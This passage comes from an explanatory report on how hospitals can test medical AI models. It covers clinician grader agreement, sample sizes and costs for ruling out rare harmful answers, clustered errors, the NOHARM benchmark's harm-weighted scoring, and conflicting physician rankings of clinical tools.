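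Even for single answers, the ICC depends on which answers the graders see. If the answers are all about equally good, they vary little for the graders to agree on, and the ICC falls even if the doctors grade just as carefully. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* reports an ICC of 0.972 for a single expert. Its experts used a structured score from 0 to 24, and its six models, which ranged from GPT-5 to smaller open ones, probably produced both very good and very bad answers. The same two experts might get a much lower ICC on answers from three leading models.

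Experts can also disagree widely on a few answers even when the ICC is high. In that study, the experts gave different scores to 125 of 360 answers, and the 18 largest differences were between 3 and 8 points. If a safety test had the same pattern, those 18 answers might include the dangerous ones.

*Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support* reported a middling intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.554 for the total score. At that level of agreement, the graders gave identical totals to 43.6% of the 165 answers and totals at least two points apart to 27.9%.

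Doctors, like model judges, tend to agree more when they only have to check whether an answer contains particular content. Three physicians in the NOHARM study marked whether models' answers covered particular actions, and their average kappa was 0.784. Karaca and colleagues' surgeons had a kappa of 0.826 when they counted how many of three essential steps each answer included. In the oncology nursing study, by contrast, kappa was 0.466 for correctness. The comparison is rough because the studies used different weights and cases. A checklist's kappa also doesn't measure disagreement among the people who wrote the checklist.

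### Whether senior graders agree more

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on seniority because they reported agreement separately for two doctors with 5 years of experience and two with more than 10. The results slightly favour the senior pair. For Grok 4, only two of the 12 ICCs reached 0.75, both for the senior doctors' ratings of accuracy and safety. The lowest ICC for GPT-5 was 0.602, for the junior doctors' ratings of clarity.

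This is weak evidence because the researchers did not test whether the difference between the pairs was larger than chance would produce, and with two people in each group, it might reflect those four individuals rather than their experience. All four had also practised on the same 20 reports until their kappa reached at least 0.7, which would have narrowed any gap. Karaca and colleagues' surgeons had 19 and 20 years of experience and agreed closely, but the study had no junior pair to compare them with.

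The two senior doctors may have been stricter about poor advice than the two junior doctors. They rated Grok 4's recommendations on what to do next below 3 out of 5 in 46 of 1,200 ratings, while the junior doctors did so in 30. Each pair gave 13 ratings below 3 to Grok 4's diagnoses. Each doctor rated every response on six qualities, so a few bad responses could account for the whole difference.

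High agreement is a poor reason to choose a grader. Two doctors who know only the guideline's table might both approve trimethoprim for the 78-year-old woman and miss the potassium risk. Adding a colleague who remembers that risk would lower the panel's agreement but improve the test. A better way to choose graders is to give candidates some answers with known errors and see who finds the errors.

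Training graders together has the same limitation. It helps if a doctor has misunderstood the scale, but if the session leader wrongly thinks trimethoprim is fine, the other graders may learn to pass answers that recommend it. Agreement would then rise while the test became less accurate.

### Mistakes and real uncertainty

Some disagreement among clinicians is error. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk defined by the European Society of Cardiology. Their agreement with the reference answers (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, although nobody was wrong by two classes. Because the classes have published definitions, most of these differences probably came from misapplying the rules rather than from reasonable differences of opinion. The clinician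 who scored 0.15 would be a poor grader on this subject.

Graders can also disagree because they have different ideas of what a good answer contains. In OMNI, graders were told to imagine an expert's answer before scoring the model's. Eight of the 15 clinicians were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. A short written summary of the expected answer would probably have raised agreement, but it would also have made the panel's grading more like scoring against a rubric.

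In other cases, good doctors weigh the same facts differently. This may partly explain the low agreement in *A comparative analysis of large language models*, in which 31 cancer doctors, oral surgeons and ear, nose and throat specialists rated information about mouth cancer. They agreed significantly more than chance on only 8 of 20 questions, and the highest kappa was 0.351. An oncologist and a surgeon may well want different things from the same answer. Researchers could check this by comparing agreement within each specialty with agreement between specialties.

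Averaging can hide a single grader's warning, and it can also make shared uncertainty look the same as serious disagreement. On NOHARM's scale, ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the benefit of an action is uncertain. If three doctors all give a 5, they agree that the benefit is uncertain. If they give 2, 5 and 8, the average is still 5, but they disagree about whether the action would help or harm the patient.

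Wu and colleagues deal with part of this problem by counting an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, and otherwise moving it down a level. This protects the result from one unusually strict doctor, but it discards some justified warnings. If each doctor recognised a truly severe error 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

Testers have two fairly easy ways to find out why graders disagree. They can mix some old answers into a later batch and check whether each doctor repeats the original grade. A doctor who changes the grade is adding noise, but if two doctors disagree and both repeat their grades, they probably have a real difference of opinion. Testers can also ask for a short reason with each grade, as Cornelisse and colleagues did, collecting 4,010 comments. These reasons can show whether a grader missed a fact.

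If the doctors really disagree about whether trimethoprim is acceptable for the 78-year-old woman, adding graders will not settle the question. The hospital has to decide which practice it accepts, preferably before the test. It could also require the model to tell the doctor that the choice is disputed. An answer that recommends either course without mentioning the risk would then fail.

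## How many cases a panel needs and what they cost

Once a hospital has decided what counts as a harmful answer, its panel has to read enough answers to have a good chance of meeting one. Suppose the panel reads 100 answers and finds no harm. If the model gives harmful answers at a rate p, the chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

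(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a panel finds no harmful advice in 100 answers, the upper limit on the model's rate of harm is about 3%, so the model could still give harmful advice once in every 33 answers. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the panel needs about 3,000 answers with no harm. Even one or two harmful answers raise the limit considerably.

| Answers read | Limit if none is harmful | Limit if one is | Limit if two are |
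|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

A hospital that plans for exactly 3,000 answers may reject a model that meets its standard. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted level, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 answers is only 22%.

The formula also assumes that the graders notice every harmful answer. If they notice half, 3,000 answers without a flag rule out only rates of 2 or more harmful answers per 1,000.

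### "No difference in harm" on 100 questions

When two models answer the same 100 questions, a study is likely to find a significant difference in harm only if the difference is very large. The exact version of McNemar's test gives p < 0.05 only if one model has at least six more harmful answers than the other. If one model has five harmful answers and the other has none, p = 0.06. If the models' true harm rates were 5% and 1%, and their errors were unrelated, the study would miss the difference about four times in five.

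If two models each give two harmful answers out of 100, the confidence interval for the difference between their true rates extends about 5 percentage points in either direction. A tester needs roughly 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate. A finding of "no difference in harm" on 100 questions therefore mostly shows that neither model gives harmful answers very often.

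### A worked budget

Suppose a hospital wants to compare three models on 300 cases, with three clinicians grading each answer, for a total of 300 × 3 × 3 = 2,700 ratings. At four minutes per rating, the work takes 180 hours. At $150 an hour, it costs $27,000, or $10 per rating. The next table shows other designs at the same prices. The last column assumes that the graders miss nothing.

| Design | Ratings | Hours | Cost | Harm rate ruled out if no answer is harmful |
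|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, three models, three graders | 2,700 | 180 | $27,000 | 1% |
| 900 cases, three models, one grader | 2,700 | 180 | $27,000 | 0.33% |
| 3,000 cases, one model, three graders | 9,000 | 600 | $90,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 cases, three models, three graders | 27,000 | 1,800 | $270,000 | 0.1% |

Extra graders make each verdict more reliable but do not add cases, so 900 ratings of 300 answers still cover only 300 answers. The budget excludes the time needed to collect cases, recruit graders and settle disagreements.

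The price of $10 is close to the $9.17 per assessment reported in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Experts in that study graded answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, and each assessment covered 11 qualities. Checking an answer cost more than having a general practitioner write one, which cost $5.43 per question. One assessment of one model's answers to all 5,609 questions would have cost about $51,000. The team graded a random 524 instead.

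The researchers then dropped 18 of those 524 questions because the graders could not settle differences of more than one point. Dropping them makes sense when comparing average quality, but it would be a serious loss in a search for rare harm. The 18 questions are 3.4% of the sample, which is larger than the harm rates a hospital would be trying to rule out.

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, graded a similar fraction in Kenya, 507 of 5,107 cases. Grading five models on 11 qualities required 27,885 scores, even with one reading of each answer.

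Automated grading costs far less. In the Rwandan study, a model's answer in English cost $0.0035. A model judge also has to read the answer and a rubric. If that made it cost ten times as much per answer, grading all 900 answers in the budget would cost about $32.

Rutunda and colleagues conclude that human grading is unsustainable as a way to oversee a tool in use. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and if each asked one question every working day, checking every answer would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 per assessment that the researchers paid. That is a good argument against using doctors to catch every bad answer, but a weaker one against using them to estimate how often bad answers occur, since the sample needed for an estimate hardly depends on how many questions people ask. At the full price, assessing 3,000 random answers once each would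 cost about $27,500 a year.

### What speed and self-selection do to quality

Medieval's 27 clinicians gave 9,856 ratings, or about 365 each. At four minutes per rating, the grading would take each clinician 24 hours and cost nearly $99,000 in total. For Real-POCQi, Feng and colleagues had 149 doctors make 1,156 comparisons, or about eight each. Doctors took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and choose between them on five qualities.

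One published pair of answers, about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, runs to more than 500 words. Reading 500 words at 240 words a minute takes just over two minutes, which would use up the whole 127 seconds. If that pair is typical, many doctors must have skimmed. An experienced specialist can often tell at a glance which answer is better organised or closer to normal practice, so skimming may have little effect on which answer they prefer. It is a bigger problem in a test of harm, where the grader has to notice one wrong dose near the end or a missing warning.

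Feng and colleagues excluded 18 ratings that took less than 10 seconds. This removes ratings from people who clicked without reading, but not from those who read only half. Answers with known errors, which also help in choosing graders, show whether the fast graders miss more. The share of these errors that the whole panel catches shows how far to adjust the 3/n limit.

Recruiting doctors was harder than grading. OpenEvidence, which ran the survey, emailed 12,000 doctors in June 2026. 214 responded and 149 finished (1.2% of those emailed), although doctors who finished were paid. The team had prepared 3,600 questions in 36 specialties, but doctors rated only 620 of them, in 30 specialties.

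Doctors who answer such an email may have more free time than their colleagues or more interest in AI. Doctors with an OpenEvidence account were almost twice as likely to respond as those without one (2.4% against 1.3%). OpenEvidence did well with both groups, but by a smaller margin among doctors without an account. Self-selection would probably distort an absolute safety rating more than a comparison between models, because an enthusiast may be lenient towards every model, and the comparison would not reveal this. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by choosing its own staff and giving them protected time to grade.

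### OpenAI's 99.6%

Developers can afford much larger reviews. Physicians have reviewed 700,000 answers for OpenAI, which would cost $7 million at $10 per answer. For the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of responses as safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*.

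The remaining 0.4% is about 28 conversations if each counts once. The number of bad responses would be higher if OpenAI counted every response in a longer conversation separately. For a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 0.6%, so chance is a minor concern, and knowing what the sample represents is the harder problem.

The conversations covered clinical care, documentation and research, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by TechTarget. Editing a letter is less likely to hurt a patient than choosing a drug. If half the conversations were about care and all 28 failures were among them, the failure rate for care would be 0.8%. The doctors also advised OpenAI, and people who know a tool well may ask it better questions than newcomers would.

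Doctors who rate answers to their own questions may also miss errors, however well they know the patient, because they often ask when they don't know the answer. OpenAI used a stronger method to check citations, in which three independent physicians specified the correct sources for 355 examples. A hospital could do the same for safety on a small sample, by having clinicians who haven't seen the model's answer write down what a safe answer must contain.

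Finally, a reader needs to know what the 28 failures were. They could be outdated references or dangerous doses, and they could be scattered or all concern one drug. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, which uses deliberately difficult tasks and detailed rubrics, so 99.6% is hard to interpret without a description of the questions and the scale. Doctors send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues, so even if 0.4% is the right failure rate, it would mean more than 4,000 failures a day.

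### Errors that cluster

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of the average harm rate, but the average can hide a topic on which the model is nearly always wrong. Suppose one question in 500 asks which antibiotic to give a patient on spironolactone and ramipril, and a model always recommends trimethoprim. A random sample of 300 questions would contain no such question 55% of the time. If it contained one, the panel would report a harm rate of 0.3%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that the model gets every such case wrong.

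A study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* found this pattern in models' answers to parents' questions about children's eyesight and ADHD. The researchers screened ten model families with a 200-item benchmark and gave the best four two further tests (Yesil, 2026, *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*). Two clinicians graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a third resolved disputes.

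| | Standard questions | Complex scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 480 | 360 |
| Answers that directed the family correctly | 477 | 339 |
| Safety failures | 8 | 13 |
| Where the failures occurred | Two groups of related questions | Two scenarios |

A panel that left out those two groups of questions would have found no safety failures among the standard questions. In the complex scenarios, nine of the 13 failures came from the 120 answers to prompts worded to invite a risky reply, a rate of 7.5%, compared with 1.7% for the other 240 answers. Yesil notes that failures occurred in too few groups of questions to show which of the four models was safest.

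Medieval's fabrications were also clustered, with 17 of the 40 in prenatal diagnosis. A hospital that left out that area would have found only the other 23 and had no reason to suspect there were more.

Testers often ask many versions of each case, which makes a sample look larger than it is. If a model mishandles one version, it will probably mishandle others. With n answers in total, m answers per scenario and a correlation of ρ between failures within a scenario, the sample is worth about

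n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. *When conviction outpaces evidence*, a study of adults who ask a chatbot whether they have ADHD, collected 1,440 responses from three models but used only 24 basic scenarios. Each model therefore gave 480 responses, 20 per scenario. With a correlation of 0.3, those 480 would be worth about 72 independent ones. If the answers within a scenario always failed or succeeded together, they would be worth 24.

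The repeated versions were still useful because they isolated what made the models fail. When the user became more convinced of having ADHD without adding matching clinical evidence, 22.2% of responses failed on "diagnostic boundaries", the study's term. When the user added informative clinical details instead, 9.6% did. Variations like these are a good way to study a known weakness, but a tester needs more scenarios to find unknown ones.

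### Making expert time go further

The most direct remedy for clustering is to deliberately sample dangerous topics, such as drug doses in kidney disease, pregnancy, or users who press for a particular treatment. The tester then has to weight the results by how common each topic is in practice. If high-risk questions made up 5% of what doctors ask, to use an invented figure, they would count for 5% of the overall result.

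| Type of question | Share of real use | Answers graded | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The raw rate is 11/300, or 3.7%. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 1%. The hospital should look at both rows as well as the total, since it may decide to block the high-risk topics and allow the rest. About half of the weighted rate comes from a single harmful answer to an ordinary question, so targeting is much better for finding dangerous topics than for measuring the overall rate precisely. The tester also needs some random cases to find dangerous topics that nobody thought to target.

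Using fewer graders on easy cases saves more money. In the $27,000 budget, one clinician could read all 900 answers, and two more could read only the answers the first flagged and a random tenth of the rest. If the first clinician flags 8%, the total falls from 2,700 ratings to about 1,210. The hospital could save nearly $15,000 or use the full budget to grade about 670 cases instead of 300.

The gain in safety is smaller than the extra cases suggest. Suppose each doctor catches half of the harmful answers, independently of the others. Three doctors would together catch 87.5%, so having all three read 300 cases would be equivalent to having a perfect grader read about 262. One doctor reading 670 cases would be equivalent to a perfect grader reading 335. The random tenth adds a little to that and lets the hospital estimate how many harmful answers the first reader misses. A model judge that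 the hospital has validated could also do some of this sorting.

Reusable rubrics take longer to pay off. If writing and reviewing a rubric takes one hour per case, rubrics for 300 cases cost $45,000. A fresh panel of three graders costs $9,000 per model, so the rubrics recover their cost after about five models, ignoring the small cost of the judge. Rubrics that rate the harm of possible actions, covered in the next section, are especially suitable for reuse.

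### When results expire

A panel's verdict applies to the version of the model it graded. Rutunda and colleagues began collecting questions in December 2024 and published their results in February 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 performed best. Real-POCQi was much quicker. It tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026, but by November the InclusionMed Collaboration was testing GPT-6.1 Sol. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of collecting new ratings after each update is a barrier to keeping such tests current.

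If a supplier updates its model every three months, grading 300 cases each time with three clinicians costs $36,000 a year. The hospital can save money by reusing the cases and any written standards, and having clinicians read only the answers whose recommendation has changed. If 15% of the recommendations change, the panel needs 135 ratings, which cost $1,350 per update. Clinicians also need to check some answers whose recommendation hasn't changed, because the new version may recommend the same drug but leave out a warning.

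This works only if the hospital knows the model has changed. OpenEvidence gave no version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify what they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026. A hospital that buys such a tool should require notice of updates in the contract. It can also ask the tool the same few dozen questions every week and call the clinicians back when the advice changes.

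## Scoring the harm in each recommendation

A hospital can use NOHARM to test each model update without paying for a new panel, because the doctors behind it rated possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, rather than any one model's answers. Wu and colleagues have revised the test since it appeared in December 2025, so figures from different versions don't always match.

### From a consultation to a list of actions

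The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 of these and removed the older ones and those without a reply, which left 4,356. From these, three physicians picked 149 that had enough detail and clinical importance. They altered ages, test results and other details so nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed each case, and a single rejection excluded it. The final set has ten cases in each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and infectious diseases.

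Each of these 100 cases also has ten altered versions. A language model proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item in the medical history, and specialists chose ten that would make the case read differently without changing the right advice. For the 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection, a suitable change might be a history of mild hay fever. The original and altered cases together make 1,100 tasks.

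The team built the list of actions by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case. The models produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician merged the duplicates with the help of two language models, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a group of 29 rated each action, producing 12,747 ratings.

Wu and colleagues based their scale on the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which doctors rate from 1 to 9 whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. They tied the numbers to the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm.

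| Rating | Should the model recommend it? | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Yes | Severe, moderate or mild harm if the model leaves it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No harm counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | No | Mild, moderate or severe harm if the doctor follows it |

Doctors could also mark actions as equivalent. An answer can therefore recommend either pivmecillinam or fosfomycin and get full credit.

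### Scoring one answer by hand

A language model first splits an answer into separate actions and matches them to the list, and a second model checks the matches. Each action on the list then counts as fully, partly or not addressed, with half credit for a partial match. The software gives a weight of 1 to actions in the mild tier, 8 to moderate and 24 to severe. Uncertain actions get a weight of one-third. The two basic measures are

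precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all the listed actions recommended

recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all the appropriate actions on the list.

Precision falls when a model recommends something harmful, and recall falls when it leaves out something useful. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Here is a short list for the woman with the bladder infection, with invented ratings.

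| Possible action | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe pivmecillinam or fosfomycin | 9 | 24 |
| Say when she should seek help | 8 | 8 |
| Check for fever | 7 | 1 |
| Order a kidney scan | 5 | 1/3 |
| Stop the ramipril permanently | 2 | 8 |

Suppose one answer includes all three appropriate actions but also tells the doctor to stop the ramipril. Its precision is 33/41, or 80%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 89%. An answer that recommends only the antibiotic has 100% precision, a recall of 24/33, or 73%, and an F1 of 84%. The harmful answer still scores higher, as it did under the HealthBench rules, but by a much smaller margin.

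If all three doctors consider stopping the ramipril severely harmful and give it a 1, its weight rises to 24 and F1 falls to 73%, so the thin answer would now score higher on weights alone. NOHARM also gives zero for the whole case to any answer with a severe error, whether of commission or omission, a kind of strict rule that HealthBench lacks.

Because a severe rating has to be unanimous, the rule also makes single cases sensitive to one doctor's opinion. If two doctors gave the ramipril advice a 1 and the third gave it a 2, its rating would drop from severe to moderate and the answer's score would rise from 0 to 89%. Over the whole test, however, the rule has little effect on how the models rank. Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the final score and a version without the zero rule or the correction for length.

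Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes hardly affected the ranking. That is a good way to get a stable ranking, but the weights don't reflect a medical judgement that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, so an F1 of 80% has no clinical meaning of its own. A hospital will learn more from the share of cases with a severe error, which Wu and colleagues also report.

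### Results for 24 systems

The July 2026 version covers 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm if the doctor followed the advice exactly. The clinical tools did better than the general models.

As a control, the team scored an answer that only reassures the doctor and recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Its errors must all be omissions, so no omission could count as severe in the other 63% of cases.

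That makes the models' results look worse. If about four-fifths of the weakest system's severe errors were omissions, it left out something vital in roughly 20 of every 37 cases where such an omission was possible. The best system did so in at most 3 of 37.

The comparison with doing nothing is still useful because it counts the harm of refusing to answer. By this measure, a product that declined every question would be less safe than the worst model tested. Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that critics of these tools should ask "compared with what?", since many patients wait a long time for a specialist. But doing nothing is an easy standard to beat, because a family doctor without a model would usually look something up, treat the patient or refer her. The randomised study of 101 physicians, which a later section covers, provides a fairer comparison.

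Irrelevant changes to a case affected the answers. Wu and colleagues took each system's worst score across several versions of the same case and found that it fell as they included more versions. Weaker models' scores fell proportionally more. Chance explains some of this fall, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the worst of ten scores is nearly always lower than the worst of two. A tester could separate chance from the effect of the changes by also asking the original question ten times. The cause of a bad answer makes no difference to the patient, but rewording questions would let a hospital fix only the errors caused by irrelevant details.

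The altered versions add less statistical information than their number suggests. Wu and colleagues report that results for versions of the same case had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions per case, the formula for clustered answers gives

1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 183 and 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.85) = 116,

so the 1,100 tasks are worth somewhere between 116 and 183 independent ones. With a sample of that size, a severe error rate of 2.9% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 7%. The test can clearly separate the best system from the worst, but not from one with a rate of 4%. Wu and colleagues took the clustering into account in their own intervals and marked a group of leading systems that they could not tell apart.

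Other tests combined models, with a second model revising the first one's answer or a final model merging several independent answers. The best combinations outperformed the models they were made of, and the top three all used GPT-5.5 as the final model. Adding models could also make the result worse if they were poorly chosen or ordered.

### Why most severe errors were omissions

Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors in the July version. A panel that looks only for dangerous statements would therefore miss most of the severe errors that NOHARM counted. A doctor who reads a fluent and correct plan may not notice that it lacks an urgent blood test, but NOHARM's list makes such gaps visible.

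Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models. For each standard deviation decrease in a model's F1, the odds that a severe error involved an omission were 1.32 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.64). As models improve, dangerous recommendations may therefore make up a larger share of severe errors. A hospital choosing between leading systems should compare omissions and dangerous recommendations separately.

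Part of the imbalance, though, comes from the method. The software penalizes a model for omitting any appropriate action on the list, but it penalizes a harmful recommendation only if that is on the list too. If a model recommends something dangerous that none of the eight original models suggested, the software finds no match and deducts nothing. NOHARM can therefore undercount errors of commission, but not omissions of listed actions.

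The software may also count an action as missing when an answer implies it without stating it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if an answer recommends treating the woman "with the usual safety advice", most doctors would understand that this includes when to seek help, but a strict matcher might give it no credit.

These two biases probably don't explain the whole result. The omission share would fall from 80% to 50% only if the test had missed three dangerous recommendations for every one it found. That seems unlikely, since the team deliberately collected bad suggestions from eight models, but ruling it out would require reading the recommendations that matched nothing.

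### Whether exam scores predict harm

NOHARM can help show whether models that know more also make fewer harmful errors, which exam scores alone can't establish. In the December 2025 version, safety correlated at 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and at 0.64 with scores on LMArena, where members of the public vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Squaring these correlations shows that each benchmark accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety between models.

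MedQA did less well, even though it is the only medical test of the three. Its scores correlated significantly only with restraint (0.51), NOHARM's measure at the time of how well a model avoided unnecessary or inappropriate actions. One plausible reason is that exam questions reward a model for rejecting wrong options and never require it to produce a full plan.

A later version of the abstract, covering 28 models, was more positive about the other benchmarks. It reported that safety correlated with general intelligence and medical knowledge across all the models, but that this relationship did not hold among the best ones. The highest rate of potential severe harm was 22.6% in that version and 24.6% in the July version. Because the two versions covered different models, the rise does not mean that models became more dangerous.

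The July text keeps the later conclusion. General ability and the public's preferences both correlate with NOHARM scores across all the models, but among the top half of models on each benchmark, general ability carries "almost no signal" about the rate of severe harm.

Some loss of correlation is inevitable in the top half, because those models differ less from one another. If r is the correlation across all models and u is the spread of scores in the top half divided by the spread in the whole group, the expected correlation in the top half is

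r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

For scores that follow a bell curve, u is about 0.60, so taking December's 0.61 for r gives a correlation of 0.42 in the top half. "Almost no signal" describes a weaker correlation, but with only 10 to 20 models in the top half, a true correlation of 0.42 could easily produce an observed one near zero, so the data don't prove that knowledge stops mattering once models are good. They are enough to show that a hospital can't use a small lead on a general benchmark to choose the safer of two strong models.

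Wu and colleagues compared the best models released up to each date and found that MedQA scores had risen quickly towards the maximum, while NOHARM scores had improved modestly. Good models all score above 94% on MedQA, so NOHARM has more room to distinguish between them, though this advantage may not last long.

### Public cases, private cases and company claims

NOHARM has a public test set and a private one. Anyone can download the public material and the scoring software, so a hospital can test its own system and see why an answer lost points. The private set protects against developers training their models on the public cases, deliberately or not. For the clinical tools, Wu and colleagues also asked the companies for connections that would not store the questions, and shared only technical details with them.

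Companies now use the results in their marketing. AMBOSS, which sells a medical reference for doctors, reports that its tool LiSA had the highest F1, 86.15%, and the lowest rate of severe errors. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, claims first place in the same benchmark for Doximity, where he is head of medical AI. The two claims may refer to different versions or measures. The ranking of the top systems means little if they are statistically tied.

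A third company, Medscape, has since reported a higher score. Its Clarus model scored 88.6% on "NOHARM v2", compared with 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0% for the three best published rivals, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, a press release from November 2026. If the score weights all 100 cases equally, one case can change it by up to a point, because a severe error turns a perfect score on that case into zero, so the 2.4-point lead could come from three cases.

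Medscape ran its own test, while Wu and colleagues ran theirs on tools whose makers had not seen the cases. A buyer should ask whether a company's score comes from the public or the private set, and whether the company adjusted its product after seeing the public cases. The product could benefit without memorising any answers, because an instruction always to add follow-up plans and warning signs would raise recall on many cases at once. That instruction might also make the product safer, but it could add standard warnings that doctors learn to skip.

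Wu and colleagues suggest that automated checks for harm could become a standard part of how regulators clear these products. Only the private set would be suitable for that purpose, and the regulator would have to replace its cases from time to time.

### How far to trust the harm rates

The main objection to NOHARM is that it measures the harm doctors expect, without observing any patients who received the advice. A rate of 24.6% therefore does not mean that a quarter of patients would be hurt. Wu and colleagues accept this and describe the rates as indicators for these cases, not rates of real events. They also warn against relying on doctors to catch errors. Doctors are busy and may check a tool less carefully the more often it is right.

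The severe error rate also depends on the matching software. In 1,410 checks, the software agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.804. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of a Gemini model for the second stage gave 0.816, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. But even rare matching mistakes matter when the best tools make so few severe errors. If 37% of cases each had two vital actions, and the software failed to recognise 4% of the vital actions a model recommended, a perfect model would appear to make a severe error in 0.37 × (1 − 0.96²), or 2.9%, of cases, which equals the best rate in the July results. A hospital should therefore have a clinician read every answer that the software marks as a severe error. For a good system, that is only a few dozen answers out of 1,100.

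The cases are also a narrow sample. They all come from one health system, and they are questions that were slightly puzzling for a primary care doctor but seldom urgent. Wu and colleagues say the results may not apply to hospital patients or simple visits. To limit the influence of local habits, they recruited reviewers from different institutions where they could, and the reviewers edited 61% of the cases, partly to remove advice specific to one institution. But the ratings still reflect practice at American academic centres. Hospital doctors in England, who follow NICE's choice of antibiotics, might rate some of the same actions differently.

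Because every specialist had to approve each case and its recommendations, the test also excluded disputed ones, much like the exam sets. It therefore shows how often models fail when experts agree on the answer, but gives little evidence of how models handle cases on which experts disagree.

Critics can also object that the score rewards thorough answers. Longer answers cover more of the listed actions and lose few points for unnecessary ones. If a perfect answer to the bladder infection case also recommended five tests of uncertain value, its precision would be 33/34.7, or 95%, and its F1 would fall by only 2.5 points. Yet unnecessary tests can lead to further procedures that hurt the patient, as Brodeur warned about diagnostic models. The doctors rated only medical harm to the patient, so the cost of the tests didn't affect the score.

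Wu and colleagues correct for length by reducing recall in proportion to an answer's length beyond 1,573 characters, or about 250 words, the length of the longest reference answer based on the experts' ratings. Longer answers still had higher recall after the correction, though the advantage was smaller. That is reasonable to the extent that the extra words contain something the patient needs. But the score doesn't measure whether a busy doctor would find the one vital action in a list of fifteen.

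A hospital can correct the weakness of the fixed list with modest effort. The software can set aside every recommendation that matches nothing on the list, and clinicians can rate those actions on the same nine-point scale and add them. If one model unexpectedly recommends stopping the ramipril, a clinician needs to rate that advice only once, and the software will then recognize it in the output of every later model.

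## Why clinician panels can rank the same tools differently

NOHARM ranked retrieval-based clinical tools above general models. In June 2026, two research teams had blinded panels of American doctors make much the same comparison and got opposite results. A team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* that three general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Feng and colleagues then found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to three general models on every quality they rated.

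### The NYU panel

The first version of the NYU paper had no panel. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that OpenAI had written HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only judge, and that another OpenAI model was among the top performers.

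In response, the team replaced the single judge with three from different companies, switched to newer general models and recruited 12 physicians. It gave six systems, including the AI summary in Google's search results, 100 queries that clinicians had put to NYU's internal GPT service during their work. Three of the physicians graded each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The scores below come from *Medicine*, Dennstädt's summary for the news site heise.

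| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' average (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

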